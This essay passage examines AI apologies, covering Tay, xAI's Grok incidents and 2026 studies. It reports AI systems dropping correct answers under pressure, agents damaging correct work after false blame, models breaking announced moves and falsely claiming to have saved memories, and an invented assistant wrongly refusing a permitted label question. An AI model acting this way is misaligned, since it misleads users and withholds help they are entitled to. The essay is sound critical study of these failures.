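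This happens only if people take the robot's apology seriously. Kureha's evidence includes Erica, an android that Hiroshi Ishiguro and his colleagues programmed to say sorry when it couldn't make out what someone had said. If it failed again, it could tell the person to speak louder and more clearly. The researchers wanted the robot and the user to share responsibility for the breakdown so that the user would keep trying, an arrangement that gave no responsibility to the engineers who built the speech recognition.

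Kureha also worries about what happens after a robot apologizes. In an example he takes from Borenstein, Howard and Wagner, who wrote about robots in children's medicine, a robot accidentally injures a child, apologizes and promises to do better, and the child trusts it again although nobody has fixed it. A reviewer of Kureha's paper suggested that the robot could report the error to its developers whenever it apologized. Kureha replied that the listener still couldn't tell whether the developers had done anything about it.

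He leaves aside cases in which a person also apologizes, because he doesn't see what the robot would add. But an assistant could at least pass on its developer's apology in the middle of the night, much as an interpreter passes on a speaker's, if the developer had really made one.

### Whether users only play along

People often treat robots as though they had minds. In experiments, they have kept a robot's secrets, felt shy about changing clothes in front of one, and hesitated to switch one off when it begged them not to. But when asked directly, they often say robots have no life or emotions. Some researchers therefore compare them to novel readers, who can fear for a character without believing she exists. If people who accept a robot's apology are playing along in the same way, they haven't misplaced any blame.

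Kureha answers with research on how people think about minds. People distinguish the ability to feel from the ability to act and control oneself, and they link responsibility to self-control. They resist the idea that robots have feelings, but not the idea that robots can act. So someone could regard Erica's regret as make-believe and still seriously think Erica was partly to blame. Kureha admits there is no conclusive evidence either way.

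He adds that even a fiction can change how people behave, especially when they help create it and it moves around in the real world. This answer is weaker, since he also admits that nobody has established that violent video games make players violent. But a robot's apology can do harm without so dramatic an effect. A user might enjoy the performance, feel better, and never complain to the company, which could have fixed the fault.

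### Hired apologizers

Kureha doesn't conclude that robots should never apologize. When Erica mishears someone, its developers haven't done anything very wrong, and a little misplaced blame does no great harm. He compares this to a robot that congratulates itself on a good conversation. The robot would be taking credit that belongs to its engineers, but that would hardly matter.

People also misplace blame when they apologize. Sara Takanashi, a Japanese ski jumper, apologized after officials at the Beijing Olympics disqualified her over her suit, and the public debated whether she had needed to. Businesses called apology agencies supply people who, for a fee, apologize for something the client did. Kureha thinks these practices may be undesirable but that people don't always forbid them, and that it is unfair to demand more of robots than of ourselves.

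The comparison with hired agents gives him less support than he needs. If the victim thinks the agent is the culprit, the apology deceives them, and people may tolerate it only because they don't find out. If the victim knows who the agent is, the agent has no more standing to apologize than the insurer who paid for the neighbour's fence. The client has also at least noticed the wrong, decided that it calls for an apology, and paid for one, whereas a developer may not know that anything has happened when its chatbot apologizes to a user.

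Kureha has doubts about using human customs as a guide. He suggests building a robot that pointedly never apologizes, to make people wonder why they apologize so much for small things.

For ordinary robots, he would decide case by case, based on how badly the people behind the robot have behaved, how much harm the apology might do, and how far users hold the robot responsible. Young children need more protection because they can't always tell fiction from reality. On this view, a robot may apologize for mishearing a word, but not for a serious wrong.

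That is a sensible rule for people to apply afterwards, but a chatbot would have to apply it during the conversation. The carer's assistant refused to answer a question about a painkiller, which seemed minor until the carer described the night that followed. A developer could deal with this by having the assistant tell any user who reports real harm how to reach someone at the company.

### Microsoft and Tay

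Kureha's example of a serious wrong is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Within a day, users had provoked it into posting hate speech. On March 24, a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On March 25, the company published an apology by Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research.

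In that statement, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Lee wrote that the company was "deeply sorry", had made "a critical oversight" and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". Microsoft had taken Tay offline and would bring it back only when the company could better anticipate such attacks.

Lee's apology has obvious faults. He described Tay's posts as reprehensible but did not say what was in them, and he offered nothing to the people they insulted. He also used the apology to mention that 40 million people were using Microsoft's Chinese chatbot and to call the research challenges ahead "exciting".

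But Microsoft was right to apologize for its own failure to prepare, rather than on behalf of a chatbot. On Thursday it had made the excuse that users had made Tay do it. By Friday it had accepted that it should have expected such users. Because the failure was its own, it had standing to apologize. If Tay had posted the apology instead, people might have thought less about how Microsoft had tested it.

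### xAI's apology of July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people publicly on Musk's social network, X. On July 8, 2025, it began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes an exchange in which a user asked which historical figure would be best at dealing with Jewish people, and Grok named Hitler.

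That weekend a long apology appeared on Grok's own account. Ha (2025), in *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'*, wrote that the posts appeared to be an official statement from xAI and not the chatbot's output. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, also attributed them to the company.

The statement was unusually detailed, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) shows. After saying "we deeply apologize", xAI explained that an update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had restored some old instructions for 16 hours. It quoted the lines it thought were responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. The company said it had removed the old code and was publishing Grok's new instructions,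 which outsiders could check.

xAI was less forthcoming about blame. It said that the update had brought the instructions back "unexpectedly", much as a driver might say that the brakes had failed. But somebody at xAI had presumably written the instructions, just as a driver may have serviced his own brakes.

The explanation was also disputed. The historian Angus Johnston pointed to a widely shared example in which nobody in the thread had posted anything bigoted before Grok did, according to Samaa TV's *xAI issues apology for horrific behaviour by Grok AI chatbot*. On July 12, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through Grok's instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports. If he was right, removing a few lines from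 the instructions would not have been enough. An apology is supposed to settle what happened, but the company's owner gave a different explanation almost at once.

Meanwhile, Grok was answering people from the same account. When one user complained about the repair, it replied, "Nah, we fixed a bug". Readers had to work out that "we" meant the company in one post and came from the chatbot in another.

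### "Write a heartfelt apology"

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the resulting images, some of them of children, publicly on X. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) puts the number of sexualized images of women at 1.8 million or more.

On December 28, Grok made a sexualized image of two young girls. A few days later, a note signed "Grok" appeared on X. It said that Grok "deeply" regretted making the image, that doing so had breached ethical standards and possibly American law, and that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues".

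Grok wrote the apology after a user asked it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", according to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice*. When another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote that the image was "just pixels" and that people who couldn't handle innovation should log off. It also rewrote the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a clownish character from *Star Wars*.

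Many news organizations missed this. Newsweek reported in its headline that Grok had apologized, and User Mag's *Is anyone going to take accountability* lists many other outlets that quoted the chatbot as apologizing. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* went further, reporting that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility". But Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had requested the text. Ars Technica also checked the accounts of Grok, xAI, X's safety team and Musk on January 2 and found no official acknowledgement of the problem.

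Grok also posted a contrite reply without being asked to apologize, writing on January 2 that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." Reuters attributed the statement to Grok and asked xAI for comment, but received only the message "Legacy Media Lies" (Mishra and Sriram, 2026, *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'*). CTV News asked whether a spokesperson or the chatbot had written the statement, and got the same reply.

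X's safety team responded on January 3 without apologizing. It blamed the users who had asked for the images and warned them of the consequences, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Three days later, users could still get Grok to put women in transparent bikinis, Chan reports in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (2026).

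X announced new limits on January 14. Its safety team said it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, DW reported. Hours earlier, according to TechSpot, Musk had written that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok: "Literally zero." The accusation had mostly been about children in sexualized clothing, so he was denying something slightly different. Huo reported for NPR that X had spent the previous weeks mostly ignoring and mocking its critics.

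The statements compare like this:

| Statement | Deed | Wrongness | Responsibility | Change | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft on Tay, 2016 | Admitted, but vaguely | Admitted | Accepted for failing to foresee the attack | Tay offline until safer | Yes |
| xAI on Grok, July 2025 | Admitted in detail | Admitted | Partly accepted; mostly put on an update | Old code removed, new instructions published | Yes |
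| Grok's "heartfelt" note | One image among a great many | Admitted | Accepted in words | A review that xAI had not announced | Doubtful |
| Grok's "defiant" note | Admitted | Denied | None | None | Doubtful |
| X's safety team, January 3 | Put on users | Illegal content condemned | None | Punishment for users | Yes |
| X's safety team, January 14 | Implied | Implied | None | New limits on Grok | Yes |

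Within about two weeks, all four of the usual answers to an accusation had appeared on X: an apology and a justification from Grok, an excuse from X, and a denial from Musk. Judged only by its words, the best was Grok's heartfelt note, which included a date, a description of the image and an explanation of why it was wrong.

A user's request for the heartfelt note does not by itself disqualify it as an apology, since many people apologize only because someone tells them to. The defiant note does more to undermine it. A child who apologized to one parent and jeered for the other, each time on request, would not have taken anything back. The heartfelt note also contained a promise on behalf of xAI, though the company had made no such promise in public and the user had no authority to speak for it.

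### What the misplaced apology changed

Techdirt blames the journalists for this, and they should certainly have checked where the text came from. But xAI made their mistake easy, because it had posted its real apology on the same account six months earlier and in January refused to say who was writing.

*Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026), an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, argues that headlines about Grok's apology let the people who built it "completely off the hook". Kureha feared almost exactly this, and the headlines show that he was right to expect misplaced blame, at least from journalists. But the consequences were more limited than the essay suggests, since authorities in three countries did not treat the chatbot as the culprit. Chan reports that by January 6 the British regulator had contacted both X and xAI, India had given X an ultimatum, and prosecutors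 in Paris had widened an investigation of the company.

Grok's posts may have done further harm by reassuring people. Someone who read that "we" were "urgently fixing" the problem would have thought a person at xAI was working on it. Techdirt cites a Wired review that found that Grok was still publishing images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Tuesday, at least 90 of them in under five minutes. A woman who had just found such a picture of herself might have waited for the fix instead of going to the police.

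### Developer or deployer

It can be unclear which company should apologize. Microsoft both built and ran Tay, but Grok involved two companies. xAI built a model that would undress people in images on request, and X let strangers prompt it under a woman's own photos and published the results. The Present Age points out that other image generators work in closed environments, where the person pictured might never know about the image. Making the image and publishing it are separate wrongs, and the users who asked for it committed another.

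Smith's rule that people have standing to apologize only for what they did works fairly well here. xAI could apologize for how it trained Grok, and X could apologize for putting Grok on its platform. X might object that Grok wasn't its product. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a closely related system, so European law required X to assess Grok's risks.

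The difficulty is greater when the developer and the deployer are separate organizations. Suppose the carer's assistant came from a chain of pharmacies, which had built it on another company's model. The chain could say that the model was too cautious, the developer could say that the chain should have adjusted it, and the carer would be left with two excuses. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Kureha's answer is that the organization that includes the developers and operators should accept responsibility. That works for Microsoft, where one organization includes both, but here they belong to different organizations.

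The pharmacy chain should apologize without waiting for the developer, just as a restaurant that serves bad oysters apologizes without waiting for its supplier. The carer dealt with the chain and may not know who made the model. Only the developer can retrain the model, so the chain can't promise that on its own, but it can promise to change its own settings, tell the developer what happened, and stop using the model if nothing improves.

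### Behaviour that nobody intended

In 2004, Andreas Matthias called a more basic problem the "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can control what it does. As machines become more autonomous, nobody can fully control them, so it seems unfair to blame any particular person. The machine can't be responsible either. A machine may therefore cause serious harm for which nobody seems fully responsible and nobody has the standing to apologize.

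Kureha replies that robots like Erica aren't autonomous enough to create such a gap. That is true of a robot that asks people to speak up, but less reassuring when an agent spends a month arranging a patient's care by itself.

Microsoft's apology suggests a better answer: a company can apologize for failing to guard against a kind of harm it could have foreseen, even if it couldn't have foreseen each instance. No one at Microsoft could have predicted each of Tay's posts, but they could have predicted that people on the internet would try to make a chatbot say vile things. Similarly, a dog's owner can owe an apology for leaving the gate open without having known whom the dog would bite.

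By this test there was little or no gap in Grok's case. RAINN, an American organization that opposes sexual violence, had warned in August 2025 that people could use Grok to make nude images without consent, according to Gizmodo's *People spent the holidays asking Grok to generate sexual images of children*. That month a journalist at The Verge tried Grok's "Spicy" mode and got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. Failing to look for the danger would not excuse the company for failing to foresee it. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

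The July posts are a less clear case, because xAI may well not have expected an update to revive old instructions. But the company did choose to build a chatbot that would offend people. PolitiFact reported that Musk had asked X users in June 2025 for "divisive facts" to use in training Grok, and experts told PolitiFact that Grok's training and instructions had probably contributed to the hate speech.

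This argument leaves a gap when a careful developer has tested for every danger anyone could reasonably foresee and the system still does something terrible. A full apology would be false, because the developer did nothing wrong, but the developer can still express regret, explain what happened and help the victims. The danger is foreseeable from then on, so if the same thing happens again, the developer will have something to apologize for.

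### What a company can safely admit

Even a company that knows it is at fault may keep quiet, because anyone who sues it can use an admission as evidence. Legislators have tried to reduce this fear with apology-protection laws. In 1986, Massachusetts made expressions of sympathy after an accident inadmissible as evidence of liability in civil cases. California passed a similar law in 2000, but it does not protect statements of fault, so a driver there can safely say "I'm sorry you were hurt" but not "it was my fault".

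British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006 protects both sentences. In England and Wales, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology does not "of itself" amount to an admission of negligence or breach of statutory duty.

A law like California's encourages companies to offer sympathy without admitting fault. In the experiment by Jennifer Robbennolt that Smith reports, such a partial apology made people less inclined to settle than no apology. British Columbia's approach seems better for victims because it lets a company admit fault, which is what they most want to hear. Even if the admission can't be used against the company in court, it can still drive away customers and damage the company's reputation, and a victim can still prove the case with other evidence. This weakens the usual objection that an admission means less when it carries no legal risk.

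Fear of liability may help explain why xAI apologized in July 2025 but not in January 2026. Antisemitic posts are mostly legal in the United States, but producing images of child sexual abuse is a serious crime, and apology laws mainly concern civil claims. X may also have admitted more in private than in public. According to PTI's *Grok AI obscene content*, Indian government sources said X had "accepted its mistake" after the IT ministry warned it.

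Another explanation is commercial rather than legal. xAI could blame an accident in July, but in January Grok was doing roughly what the company had advertised when it promoted a "spicy" mode, so a sincere apology would have meant giving up part of the product. X's new limits did not go that far. Futurism reports that the separate Grok app and website were still producing nude images of real people the day after X announced the limits. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a new investigation that found explicit images still on the platform.

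A company worried about liability might even welcome a chatbot's apology. Grok wrote in its note that an image it had made might have broken American law, but xAI could dismiss that admission as machine output. This doesn't always work, since a Canadian tribunal refused to let Air Canada disown what its chatbot had told a customer. But the chance of disowning such apologies gives developers a reason to leave them uncorrected, which strengthens Kureha's objection to them.

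Some of the people in the pictures have gone to court. When Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI, the company countersued her for breaking its terms of service, according to Futurism. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is asking the High Court in London for damages, permanent safeguards and a formal acknowledgement that xAI acted unlawfully, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). Her lawyers blame how xAI built and trained Grok. If she wins, she may get an official record that xAI wronged her, but not necessarily an apology from anyone at the company.

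## Whether AI apologies track fault and lead to changed conduct

When a chatbot makes a mistake, it is usually the first to apologize, whether or not it is the one that should, and the user has to decide what the apology is worth. On accounts that stress commitment over feeling, such as Martin's and Helmreich's, a machine's apology could be worth something if it met two conditions. It would have to follow a real fault, because a speaker that apologizes just as readily when it has done nothing wrong isn't accepting responsibility. It would also have to predict better behaviour, because otherwise the user has no commitment to rely on.

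Researchers can test whether an AI system's apologies track fault and whether they lead to changed conduct without knowing whether the system feels anything. Several groups studied these questions in 2026, though most studied only one of the two.

### Apologies in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, looked for both using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player gets 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets none and the other player gets 10. A player gets fewer points by defecting, whatever the other does, but each gets fewer if both cooperate than if both defect.

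The players were two copies of the same model, either Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Mistral Large 3. The researchers told them the outcome of an opening round they hadn't played, for instance that one player had defected while the other cooperated. Each player then decided whether to apologize, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list that included remorse, repairing trust and politeness. After seeing each other's answers, the players chose their next moves. The researchers ran every combination of conditions ten times, for a total of 8,640 games. In 7,680 of these, the researchers also told the models what had supposedly happened one round earlier and who had apologized for it.

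If apologies track fault, a model should apologize much more often after defecting against a player who cooperated than after cooperating with a player who defected. In the games with one round of history, GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized almost every time in the first case and rarely in the second, a difference of 95 and 97 percentage points respectively.

The difference for Claude was only 14 points, compared with 37 without the extra round of history, so the history seems to have impaired Claude's judgment. Who had apologized before mattered most. After defecting against a cooperative player, Claude apologized about 70% of the time if both players had apologized in the earlier round, but only 23% of the time if Claude alone had. If Claude owed an apology for the latest defection, it still owed one when the other player hadn't apologized earlier, though people also get tired of being the only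 one who apologizes.

Mistral's difference was minus 11 points, so it apologized more often to a player who had just taken advantage of it. In one example from a later part of the study, it had cooperated and received the full 10 points, and it wrote, "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation." In the next example it had defected, and it wrote the same sentence. Taken literally, the first message expresses regret for cooperating, and Mistral then defected.

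### What the models did next

Ufeoshi and colleagues also recorded whether the players cooperated after the apologies. In a separate set of 480 games, a player who apologized could compensate the other by taking over some of their penalty points. The table covers cases where the apologizing player had defected and the other had cooperated, since an apology was most clearly due then. The last two columns come from the games with compensation.

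| Model | Cooperated after apologizing | Other player cooperated | Paid compensation | Both cooperated after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini reliably cooperated after apologizing, as an apologizer should. It is harder to tell whether their apologies predicted this cooperation, because they almost always apologized after defecting, which leaves too few cases without an apology to compare. They might have cooperated just as reliably without apologizing.

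Claude's apologies predicted cooperation mainly when Claude had been at fault. After defecting, it cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologized and 41% if it had not. When it had cooperated and the other player had defected, the pattern reversed, and Claude cooperated 48% of the time if it had apologized and 68% if it had not.

Mistral sometimes cooperated less after apologizing. After a round in which both players had defected, it cooperated 94% of the time if it hadn't apologized and 49% of the time if it had.

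The models' results give no support to the idea that an AI system that pays compensation is sincere in its apology, though the numbers are small. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Ohtsubo and Watanabe, who found that people consider an apology more sincere if the apologizer gives something up to make it, so compensation ought to help separate serious apologies from empty ones. Among the models, however, paying and reforming went together only for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Mistral paid every time it had defected, then defected again in 12 of the 30 games. Claude and its partner both cooperated in only 3 of the 14 games in which Claude had paid, compared with 9 of the 16 in which it had apologized without paying.

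One possible reason is that the models gave up so little, whereas a driver who pays for a fence has less money afterwards. The players saw the adjusted penalties before choosing their next moves, but the experiment then ended and the points counted towards nothing.

Ufeoshi and colleagues also report that no model paid anything after a round in which only the other player had defected. The rules guaranteed this result, because they capped compensation at the other player's penalty, and a player who has defected alone has no penalty. The models also paid nothing after both players had cooperated, which is better evidence of good judgment because the rules allowed them to pay in that case.

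The study has other limits, which Ufeoshi and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Because the models chose whether to apologize and pay, the results don't show that apologizing or paying caused anything. Whatever made Claude likely to apologize may also have made it likely to cooperate. This matters less for predicting what Claude will do next than for judging whether the apology committed it to anything.

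Each model also played only against a copy of itself, which presumably interprets an apology the same way, whereas other models may interpret it differently. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models announce their moves before making them. In mixed groups, some models treated the announcements as binding while others ignored them, and this mismatch left some models persistently worse off over ten rounds.

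The most important limit for questions of responsibility is that the researchers invented the record of past behavior. GPT-5.5 had not defected against anyone, and was apologizing for a defection described in the prompt. Its results show that it can work out from a record who would be at fault if the record were true, which Mistral failed to do, but not that it would notice if the record were false.

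### Radishes

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, had already tried blaming ChatGPT for things it had not done. In a new conversation, she complained that ChatGPT had advised her company to hire a giraffe as its chief executive, and that the giraffe now spent his days eating the courtyard trees. ChatGPT apologized for having given too little weight to "executive competency, decision-making aptitude, or opposable thumbs." It also apologized for advising her to sell a cow for three beans and for releasing dinosaurs in Central Park.

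ChatGPT may simply have been joining in the joke, as many people would, but that is a less likely explanation for its apology about radishes. Shane had never asked it about radishes, but she said it had told her to plant them too late in the season, an ordinary mistake that it might well have made. ChatGPT apologized, said it had given her timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to tailor its advice to radishes in future. Nothing in that conversation would affect its next one.

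*Who's Sorry Now* asked 162 people to choose between chatbot apologies, and they generally preferred those that explained how the error had come about. These explanations are worrying because they make it look as though somebody has gone back and checked, when ChatGPT could produce an apology with an explanation for an error that never happened.

Shane's conclusion that chatbot apologies are always improvised and therefore meaningless is too sweeping for the newer models, since GPT-5.5 and Gemini didn't apologize indiscriminately. Her test is also informal, undated and limited to one chatbot, so it can't show how common the problem is.

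### Apologizing for a correct answer

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, ran a much larger test, in which the user complained about something the models had actually said. They asked 14 models 210 questions, seeking facts, explanations or advice on subjects such as health, law and history. A simulated user then challenged each answer. Some challenges disputed the facts, while others asked for evidence, questioned the model's competence or warned that its advice could do harm. Each came in a mild, a medium and a strong version, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false." This produced 32,340 replies.

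The models apologized explicitly in 33% of their replies. They kept their original claim in 59% of the replies with an apology and 68% of those without one, so an apology was only a weak sign that a model had dropped its claim.

The models were often right to keep their claims. Alnasser and colleagues had two other models check the original answers to the factual questions, and about 96% were correct. In those cases, the fault was in the apology. For example, when a user doubted one model's correct statement that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, it replied, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error."

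Models apologized in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges, 33.1% of replies to medium ones and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. Each model faced all three versions about the same original answer, so worse answers can't explain the increase. These apologies followed the force of the complaint, as Magnus and colleagues suspected from a handful of examples.

Some of these apologies admitted no fault. Another model, challenged about the element with atomic number 8, said, "I apologize if there was a misunderstanding," then repeated that it was oxygen. Alnasser and colleagues counted this as an apology, along with the one about the Berlin Wall. The share of replies in which a model admitted a fault must therefore be lower than 33%, though the researchers don't say how much lower.

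Models also differed in whether they kept their original claim when they apologized. Grok 4.1 and two others kept it in more than 85% of their apologies, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B dropped it more often than they kept it. If the original answer was correct, dropping it is worse than apologizing and keeping it, because the user gets an empty apology and loses the correct answer.

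Nobody checked the advice in the same way, since advice often has no single right answer. When a user who had migraines three or four times a week said that a model's suggestions could cause real harm, the model wrote, "I sincerely apologize," and urged a professional evaluation. The challenges came from templates, regardless of what the model had said, so although its new answer looks like a real improvement, it might also have apologized for good advice and backed down from it.

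The labels also add uncertainty that the number of replies does not reflect. A language model labelled the replies, and it agreed with a human expert 97% of the time on whether a reply contained an apology, but only 71% of the time on whether the model that wrote the reply had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. Two human experts agreed with each other about as often on the second question, so the categories are part of the difficulty.

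### Repairing what wasn't broken

These conversations ended with the apology. But an agent that can edit files may act on its apology, and a false confession can then do more harm than annoying the user.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as agents on 365 tasks in which they faced a false accusation about finished, correct work. The files supported the work, but the agent couldn't access the evidence that would have settled the matter. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the blame at least partly in 3.5% of runs, while the small model Qwen-3.5-9B did so in 68.7%.

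The models often changed their conduct, damaging correct work in 12.5% to 60.1% of runs. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault it hadn't caused. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that the site needed the certificate for secure connections and that there was no replacement, but it removed the certificate anyway, which cut those connections off.

This complicates the idea that a good apology leads to reform, because changed conduct is worth having only if the judgment behind it is sound. If an agent confesses to a mistake it didn't make and then keeps its word by changing its conduct, everyone would have been better off if it had apologized insincerely and changed nothing.

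Claude Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern. It accepted blame in about 9% of runs but damaged the work in about 20%, so it often undid something without admitting that it had been wrong.

GPT-5.6 Sol accepted false blame in 41% of runs, which is surprising given how well its predecessor, GPT-5.5, assigned blame in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The difference may come from the tests as well as the models. The game included an undisputed statement of who had done what, whereas in the tasks an accuser's claim conflicted with what the files suggested, as usually happens when people argue about fault. Thirteen of the 14 models also made poorer use of the evidence when they had just finished the work themselves than when they had inherited it.

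Mao and colleagues gave two of the models a simple instruction not to undo verified work without new evidence that they could check. Across several software setups, false confessions fell from 39% of runs to 17%, and damage fell from 42% to 13%. Developers and deployers can therefore reduce some of the models' readiness to take the blame.

All the accusations in this study were false, however, so a model could have scored perfectly on confessions by never admitting anything, which is not the same as taking responsibility. To show that a model's apologies track fault, researchers would need to make both true and false accusations about work the model had actually done.

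### "I will do better"

Even a well-founded apology is defective if the speaker promises a change it can't make. The carer's assistant said "I will do better," but whether it could keep that promise depended on what it would retain after that night.

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises of this kind, though not apologies. They gave models 293 requests that called for later action, such as a reminder or remembering an allergy "for next time", and checked whether the system had any means of doing what it promised. Four small open-weight models with no such tools failed in 45.9% of replies, either by promising something impossible or by claiming to have done it already. The failure rate was highest, at 82%, for requests to remember something. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies, a low rate mostly because its replies stated what it couldn't do.

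When Tang and colleagues told the small models plainly that they had no memory and could act only when the user wrote, the failure rate fell to 25%. So some of these promises come from missing information about the model's situation, which is more forgivable than bad faith. But even when the small models had a way to store memories, about one in ten replies still included a false claim to have saved something.

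Meanwhile, the promise may keep the user chatting. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that ChatGPT's apologies were the strongest predictor, among everything recorded in undergraduates' conversations, that a student would keep going. Statements about what ChatGPT couldn't do predicted the opposite. This is only a correlation, but if it holds generally, a company that wants people to keep chatting has a reason to prefer "I'm sorry, I'll remember that" to "I won't remember this tomorrow."

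A model may also break a promise that it could have kept. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues compared three models' announced moves with their actual moves in six games. Claude Opus 4.6 always followed its announced moves in one game but departed from them 62% of the time in another. Llama 4 Maverick's rate of departure ranged from 10% to 99%. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, an earlier study from the same group (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that nine models departed from announced moves in 57% of cases. However, the researchers had written those announcements, and breaking someone else's promise is a lesser offence.

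Some models began keeping their word more often during a conversation without apologizing to anyone. In a game where friends split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each of them to order something expensive, Claude broke its word every time in the first round. After seeing the results, it did so 6% of the time in the second round and between 12% and 28% of the time in later rounds. GPT-5.2 got worse in a game where somebody has to volunteer for the good of the group. It broke its word in 10% of cases at first and in more than a third by the fifth round.

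None of these experiments tested whether a model that made a real mistake and apologized would repeat it in a separate conversation, which is what matters most to the carer. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) gives reason to expect a poor result from a model without lasting memory, since a correction in one session doesn't carry over to the next. A product that keeps notes might do better, and researchers could check by asking it the same question a week later.

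### What conduct can't settle

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5.5 apologized when it was at fault, paid, and then cooperated, but this record doesn't show that it was sincere. The prompt described a repeated game, in which a purely self-interested player also has good reason to make peace. Remorse, a trained habit or self-interest would explain the conduct equally well.

The reasons that models give for apologizing don't reliably show whether cooperation will follow. After defecting against a cooperative player, models often said that they were apologizing to repair trust. Both players cooperated in the next round about 74% of the time when Claude gave this reason, and about 23% of the time when Mistral did. Ufeoshi and colleagues sensibly treat these reasons as the models' statements, not as evidence of what caused their behavior.

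Failing to follow through also doesn't prove that an apology was insincere. In one game, Claude apologized, proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing Option A, and then chose Option A, which was actually defection. Claude seems to have confused the options.

On Helmreich's account, conduct like GPT-5.5's is at least relevant evidence, though one further move in a game is very little evidence. If sincerity requires remorse, we would need a different kind of evidence, which these experiments weren't designed to collect.

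## What is owed when an AI system overrides a user

In most of those experiments, the researchers knew whether a model had done anything wrong. The carer's assistant is a harder case, because it overrode a request for the sake of other people's safety, which can be the right thing to do. What the carer can fairly expect in the morning depends on which of three things happened overnight.

Suppose first that the rule was sound and the assistant applied it correctly. The assistant doesn't tell anyone how far apart to give doses of a strong opioid unless it can see the prescription, because doses given too close together can stop a patient's breathing. It explained this and gave the carer the number of a night nursing line, but nobody picked up until morning. No better rule was available for a system that couldn't see the prescription.

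Now suppose the rule was sound but the assistant misapplied it. The rule allows the assistant to explain a label that a user has sent. The carer sent a photo of the bottle's label and asked whether its wording allowed another dose at one in the morning. The assistant mistook this for a request to set the dose and refused.

Or suppose that the assistant did exactly what the developer had trained it to do, but the rule itself was bad. The developer's lawyers had read about a lawsuit, so the developer had forbidden the assistant to discuss painkiller doses with anyone, or even to suggest who could. Nobody at the company had thought about people looking after the dying.

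The carer sees much the same refusal each time and so needs an explanation first. The assistant may not be the best source, since models sometimes make up plausible accounts of how they work, while the developer can check the log and the rule.

### "I'm sorry, but I had to"

If the rule was sound and the assistant applied it correctly, nobody wronged the carer by refusing. An apology admits a wrong that a justification denies, so someone who says "I'm sorry, but I had to" can't be both apologizing for and justifying the same act. The phrase makes sense only if "sorry" expresses sympathy, or if the speaker is sorry for something else, such as having been curt.

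The assistant's reply in the invented case, "I should have answered you, and I will do better," would then be false in both halves.

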